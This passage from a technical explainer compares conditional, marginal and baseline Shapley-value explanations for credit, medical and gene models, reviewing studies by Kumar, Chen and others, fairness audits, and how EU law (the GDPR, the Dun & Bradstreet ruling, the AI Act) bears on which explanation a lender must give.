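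A second bound limits how far the model can be from an additive one within the region. For each feature, the provider calculates how much its Shapley value varies among people with the same value of that feature. If this leftover variance is at most $\varepsilon$ on average for every feature, some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$ in the region, where $d$ is the number of features. The bound grows quickly as features are added. With ten features and a leftover standard deviation of only 0.01 for each, the typical error could be as large as 0.1, which is a lot for a predicted risk.

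The cards in the heart-disease example don't fully meet the guarantee in the stability theorem. The theorem requires the tolerances to hold for every input in the region. The dotted lines come from only 50 patients, and a deep forest could behave differently for a new patient who falls between them. For a single decision tree, a provider can avoid this gap by reading the exact boundaries from the tree's splits. Günther and colleagues do this for counterfactual explanations, which tell an applicant what to change to get a different decision. They leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce misreadings.

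## Choosing the quantity for the question

Each quantity supports only some conclusions, so it makes sense to choose one based on what the user wants to know. Kumar and colleagues (2020) doubted that this would be enough to justify using Shapley values as explanations. They advised against it except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

They argue, in part, that both main value functions are defective. A conditional method needs a second model of how the features depend on one another, and its results depend on which features are included. A marginal method runs the model on inputs whose values can contradict one another. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a column that is the product of two others. A bank's debt-to-income ratio has the same problem. If an explainer keeps an applicant's debt and income but takes the ratio from someone else's record, the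 ratio no longer matches the other two numbers.

Another problem arises even when the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average 0. Knowing only one of them leaves the expected output at 0, so each feature's Shapley value is half the output, whatever the features' values are. At $(10, 0.1)$ the output is 1 and both features get 1/2, but adding 1 to the second feature would raise the output by 10, while adding 1 to the first would raise it by only 0.1.

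Kumar and colleagues devote the rest of their argument to what people want from explanations. They cite a review of social-science research by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who found that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. Shapley values measure a prediction against the average prediction, which may be an outcome nobody gets. The bank's ten applicants have an average score of 50, but each scores 20, 40, 60 or 80.

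People also choose which causes to cite. In an example that Kumar and colleagues take from Miller, either of two mutations gives a beetle long wings, but only at certain temperatures. People prefer to cite the temperature because it was necessary and neither mutation was. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley explanation splits the credit among all three causes, but the split is uneven. When a beetle with both mutations at a suitable temperature is compared with one that has neither mutation at an unsuitable temperature, the temperature gets 2/3 of the credit and each mutation gets 1/6. The explanation therefore ranks the temperature first, as people do, although it includes two causes they would leave out.

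### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues replied the same year in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, arguing that both value functions are useful in the right setting. Marginal values are true to the model because they depend on what it computes, while conditional values are true to the data because they also reflect correlations between features. They support their argument with three experiments on linear models, in which they calculated the conditional values by assuming that the features were normally distributed.

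One experiment used records of 25,535 people from an American health survey to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), so the marginal value of BMI was zero for everyone. Under the conditional function, BMI received credit because it is correlated with features the model uses, and the other features became less important than when BMI was not among the features being explained. The experiment repeats Example 1 with real data and illustrates the two definitions, but it gives no reason to prefer either one.

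The other two experiments were meant to show where each function does better. For the marginal function, Chen and colleagues used data from LendingClub, an online lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers would default, and ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then reset up to ten of the top features to their averages, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the ranking came from marginal values.

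The marginal ranking was bound to do at least as well as the conditional ranking in this test. In a logistic regression the log-odds are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal Shapley value equals how much resetting that feature to its average lowers the log-odds. Resetting the features with the largest marginal values therefore lowers the log-odds at least as much as resetting any other set of the same size.

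The conditional ranking does worse than the marginal ranking for the applicant in Example 1 with an income of 1 and a rent of 2.5. The conditional values are 0 for income and 3 for rent, so rent ranks first, but resetting it leaves the score unchanged. Income ranks first in the marginal ranking, and resetting it lowers the score by 3.

The experiment shows that the loss from using the conditional ranking is large on real data. It is less convincing as a test of advice to applicants, because the features include age, which applicants cannot change, and the test assumes that changing one entry leaves all the others the same. Frye and colleagues' comparison of how well each function predicts the output from partial inputs was biased the other way, toward the conditional expectation, which is by definition the best such prediction.

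### Finding the genes that matter

Chen and colleagues compared conditional and marginal Shapley values using measurements of gene activity in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 genes' activity plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They then trained a Lasso model, explained its predictions for many patients, and ranked the genes by their average absolute Shapley value of each kind. At every position, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking had. Both did better than a random ranking.

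The difference arises because a Lasso tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Suppose gene A affects the response, gene B does not, and their correlation is 0.9. If the Lasso keeps only B, with a coefficient of 1, the marginal value of A is zero for every patient. Under the conditional function, if both genes have a standard deviation of 1, the Shapley values have standard deviations of 0.45 for A and 0.63 for B. Gene A is then close behind B on the list, so a biologist might test it.

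If the Lasso had kept A, the same sharing of credit would have moved B up the list as a false lead. So the definitions didn't guarantee the result, and this test was fairer than the one on loans. But the simulated response was a simple sum, which suits a linear model, and the ranking averages over many patients, so it shows little about which function better explains a single prediction.

Chen and colleagues then found a faster way to get a similar result. An Elastic Net is a regression that penalises the squares of the coefficients as well as their absolute values. If two identical genes need coefficients that add up to 1, the Lasso's penalty is the same for 1 and 0 as for 1/2 and 1/2. The sum of squares drops from 1 to 1/2 when the coefficients are equal, so the Elastic Net divides the weight between the genes. Using marginal values for an Elastic Net, they found about as many of the true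 genes as with conditional values for the Lasso. Estimating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

This weakens the argument for the conditional function in research, where people can choose another model if the first one doesn't show what they are looking for. It doesn't help someone who has to explain a model a bank already uses.

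Chen and colleagues hope that future work can avoid the choice by rewriting models in terms of independent factors, for which the two functions agree. In Example 1, we could replace rent with the part of rent that income doesn't predict, giving values of 6 for income and 0 for the new factor. We could instead replace income with the part that rent doesn't predict, giving 2.4 for rent and 3.6 for the new factor. Someone would still have to choose between these, and couldn't do so from the data alone.

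The reply answers the claim that two competing value functions make Shapley values unusable. It doesn't answer the objection about products, which can't arise in a linear model. It also doesn't settle the doubts about whether Shapley values suit people's goals, since that depends on the use.

### Finding errors in a model

A programmer debugging a model wants to know what the model does with each feature. The marginal and baseline functions fit this best because they give zero to any feature the model ignores.

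Suppose software at one branch of the bank wrongly records every balance as low. An applicant with a high income and a high balance then scores 60 instead of 80. The table shows three explanations of the wrong score, using the original ten applicants as the data.

| Quantity | Income | Balance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | 29 | −19 | 10 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 20 | −10 | 10 |
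| Baseline Shapley value, with the applicant's correct record as reference | 0 | −20 | −20 |

The last row gives the error exactly, but it requires a correct record. A programmer may not have one at first, but could use a similar application from another branch instead. The conditional value for balance is close to −20 only by coincidence, because it includes the effect of guessing that someone with a low balance probably has a low income too, which isn't true of this applicant.

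Finding other faults requires different quantities. Kumar and colleagues point out that developers may also want to know whether the model relies on accidental patterns in the training data and whether it would be more accurate without a certain feature. An attribution can suggest where to look for accidental patterns, as LIME's did for the newsgroup headers. The direct way to test whether a feature improves accuracy is to retrain the model without it and compare the errors.

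Choosing the right function also doesn't ensure that people interpret the explanation correctly. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, who observed and surveyed data scientists using tools that included the shap package. Many participants misunderstood the values but still relied on them to decide whether a model was ready for use. In a company that Passi and Jackson studied in 2018, managers judged a model useful because its most important features matched their intuitions. Weerts and colleagues (2019) found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

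These studies tested how people use the tools, so they aren't evidence for or against a particular value function. They suggest that a developer should state the suspected fault first and then choose a test for it. Günther and colleagues make a related distinction for a doctor who checks a model's prediction to decide whether to trust the model. The doctor would be wrong to read marginal Shapley values as facts about how age or blood pressure relates to disease.

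### Advising a rejected applicant

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for rejected applicants because changing a feature the model ignores can't help them. That is a good reason to prefer marginal values to conditional ones, but an applicant who wants to know what to change needs a different quantity. Suppose the bank approves anyone who scores at least 70, and an applicant with a low income and a high balance scores 40.

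| Quantity | Income | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional Shapley value | −29 | +19 |
| Marginal Shapley value | −20 | +10 |
| Change in score if this entry switches between low and high | +40 | −20 |

All three rows show that the low income is the problem. With a high income, the applicant's score would be 80 and the bank would approve the loan. From the Shapley values, the applicant might think that the score would only rise to 69 or 60, which isn't enough. The Shapley values are too small because they compare the applicant with a population in which half the people have a high income.

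The sign of a Shapley value can also mislead about how changing a feature would affect the score. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the score is $2 - (x-1)^2$, and $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average score is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ gets a Shapley value of +2 but already has the highest possible score, so any change to $x$ would lower it.

Choosing a successful applicant as the baseline makes the comparison more relevant, but, as Kumar and colleagues note, the Shapley value still averages the effect of changing one entry to the successful applicant's value with other marginal contributions. The applicant needs only that effect, which is the difference between two model outputs. A counterfactual explanation searches for a change that would reverse the decision, and some methods restrict the search to features that people can change.

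Even a correct counterfactual can mislead. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old applicant whose bank tells her to raise her balance from 4,000 to 14,000 dollars. She might plan to earn 5,000 dollars more a year, save all of it, and apply again at 34. This plan assumes the model will still approve her when she is older and earns more. The bank can check by running the model on the application she expects to submit. If changing one feature would also change others in the world, as a higher income may raise a balance, estimating the total effect requires a causal model like the one behind causal value functions.

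### Learning about the world

Scientists often use a model to learn how features relate to an outcome. Conditional values suit this purpose when the model is accurate, because they also give credit to informative features that the model does not use.

van de Wiel and colleagues chose the conditional function for their cancer data for this reason. Models of gene data often use only a few of the available genes, and they cite Chen and colleagues' finding that marginal values are then a poor substitute for conditional ones. They also argue that an analysis that takes account of the direction of an influence should take account of the correlation it produces. The marginal function ignores that correlation, so asking genes to join before tumour stage would have little meaning.

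The order in which features are added can matter as much as the value function. In one simulation, a gene variable went from half as important as another feature to twice as important when it had to be added before disease state. A researcher who reports only one of these results makes a biological assumption that readers can't see in the numbers.

Van de Wiel and colleagues found that retraining the model on each subset of features can give wrong Shapley values when the model treats some features flexibly and others linearly, even though retraining seems a more direct way to study the data. If a feature with a curved effect is missing, the remaining features may need curved terms to stand in for it, which the smaller model lacks. Averaging the full model's predictions over the missing feature preserves the curved effect.

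None of these quantities shows that changing a feature would change the outcome. An epidemiologist who wants to know whether losing weight would lower the risk of death needs an experiment or a defensible causal model. Conditional values can still help researchers choose which features to investigate, as Chen and colleagues did for the genes.

### Protected traits and their proxies

A model can treat men and women differently without a column for sex, by using features correlated with it. Chen and colleagues suggest detecting this with conditional values, which can give credit to a feature the model does not use, as they did with BMI. They add that simpler methods, such as correlation analysis, can also identify proxies.

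Conditional credit shows that a trait is associated with the score, but not that the model uses the trait. Suppose half of the applicants are men, coded as +1, and half are women, coded as −1. Income has mean 0 and variance 1, and its correlation with sex is 0.3. One bank scores applicants at three times their income and ignores sex. Another ignores income and gives men 0.45 points and women −0.45. For a man with an average income, the Shapley values for sex are as follows.

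| Shapley value for sex | Bank that uses only income | Bank that uses only sex |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0.45 |

An auditor with only the conditional values for this man couldn't tell the two banks apart. The marginal values distinguish them, but a marginal value of zero doesn't clear the first bank, which might have chosen income precisely because it favours men. Manipulation can also produce a zero. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so that the explanations look fair.

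Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes another approach, which treats explanations as data. An auditor trains a second classifier to predict people's sex from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If the classifier does better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the model treats the groups differently.

This can reveal differences that a comparison of average scores would miss. Suppose a model adds two test results. Men average 1 on the first test and −1 on the second, and women the reverse. Both groups have an average score of 0, but the explanations are 1 and −1 for a typical man and −1 and 1 for a typical woman, so the second classifier can easily tell the groups apart.

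However, the classifier would also succeed with the bank that uses only income, because high values for income would be more common among men. The bank applies the same formula to everyone, so calling this different treatment requires a judgement about whether income is an acceptable criterion. The test shows that the features the model uses carry information about sex, which is more specific than conditional credit but doesn't prove discrimination.

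Ferrara describes another method that makes this judgement explicit. The auditor lists the features that are legitimate for the task, removes whatever those features explain from both the model's ranking and the protected trait, and tests whether the two are still associated. The bank that uses only income would pass if income were on the list and fail if it were left off.

An auditor should use a test like this one to find out whether men and women with the same legitimate qualifications get different scores. Marginal values show only whether the model uses the sex column. The auditor can use conditional values beforehand to find traits to examine more closely.

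### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. This wording could in principle settle which quantity a lender has to report when explaining a decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted the phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025.

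A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The company told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. Even if the statement about weights was true, she couldn't learn from it which data had counted against her, because features with equal weights contribute different amounts when their values differ.

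An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the company should disclose much more, including the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The Court of Justice held she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. Its main purpose is to let people challenge the decision.

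The Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. It also says it could be appropriate to tell them how far a change in their data would have led to a different result.

This wording favours explanations that follow the model but leaves the exact quantity open. If the model ignores rent, a conditional explanation that attributes part of the decision to rent would be misleading about which data the bank used. Marginal and baseline values avoid that mistake. The suggestion about changing the data supports reporting the model's outputs for altered inputs, which a rejected applicant also needs. But the Court says only that such information could be appropriate. It doesn't specify which changes to consider or whether the other data should stay fixed, and it doesn't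 require a number for each feature.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including some that assess loan applicants. Günther and colleagues summarise the two relevant articles as amended in 2026. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems "sufficiently transparent" for professional users, such as banks, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when the GDPR's rules on fully automated decisions don't apply, for example when a loan officer decides with the help of a score.

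Neither article specifies a value function. "Main elements" could mean the features with the largest Shapley values, the features whose change would reverse the decision, or the loan officer's reasons for following the score. Article 13 has a clearer consequence for explainers. A provider that supplies SHAP values should state the value function and the reference distribution, because a bank can't interpret the values without them. The provider could use an explanation card for this.

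The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. These obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

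Technical standards could be more specific than the Act, and a system that meets them counts as complying with the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published the quality management standard for high-risk systems and were still working on the others.
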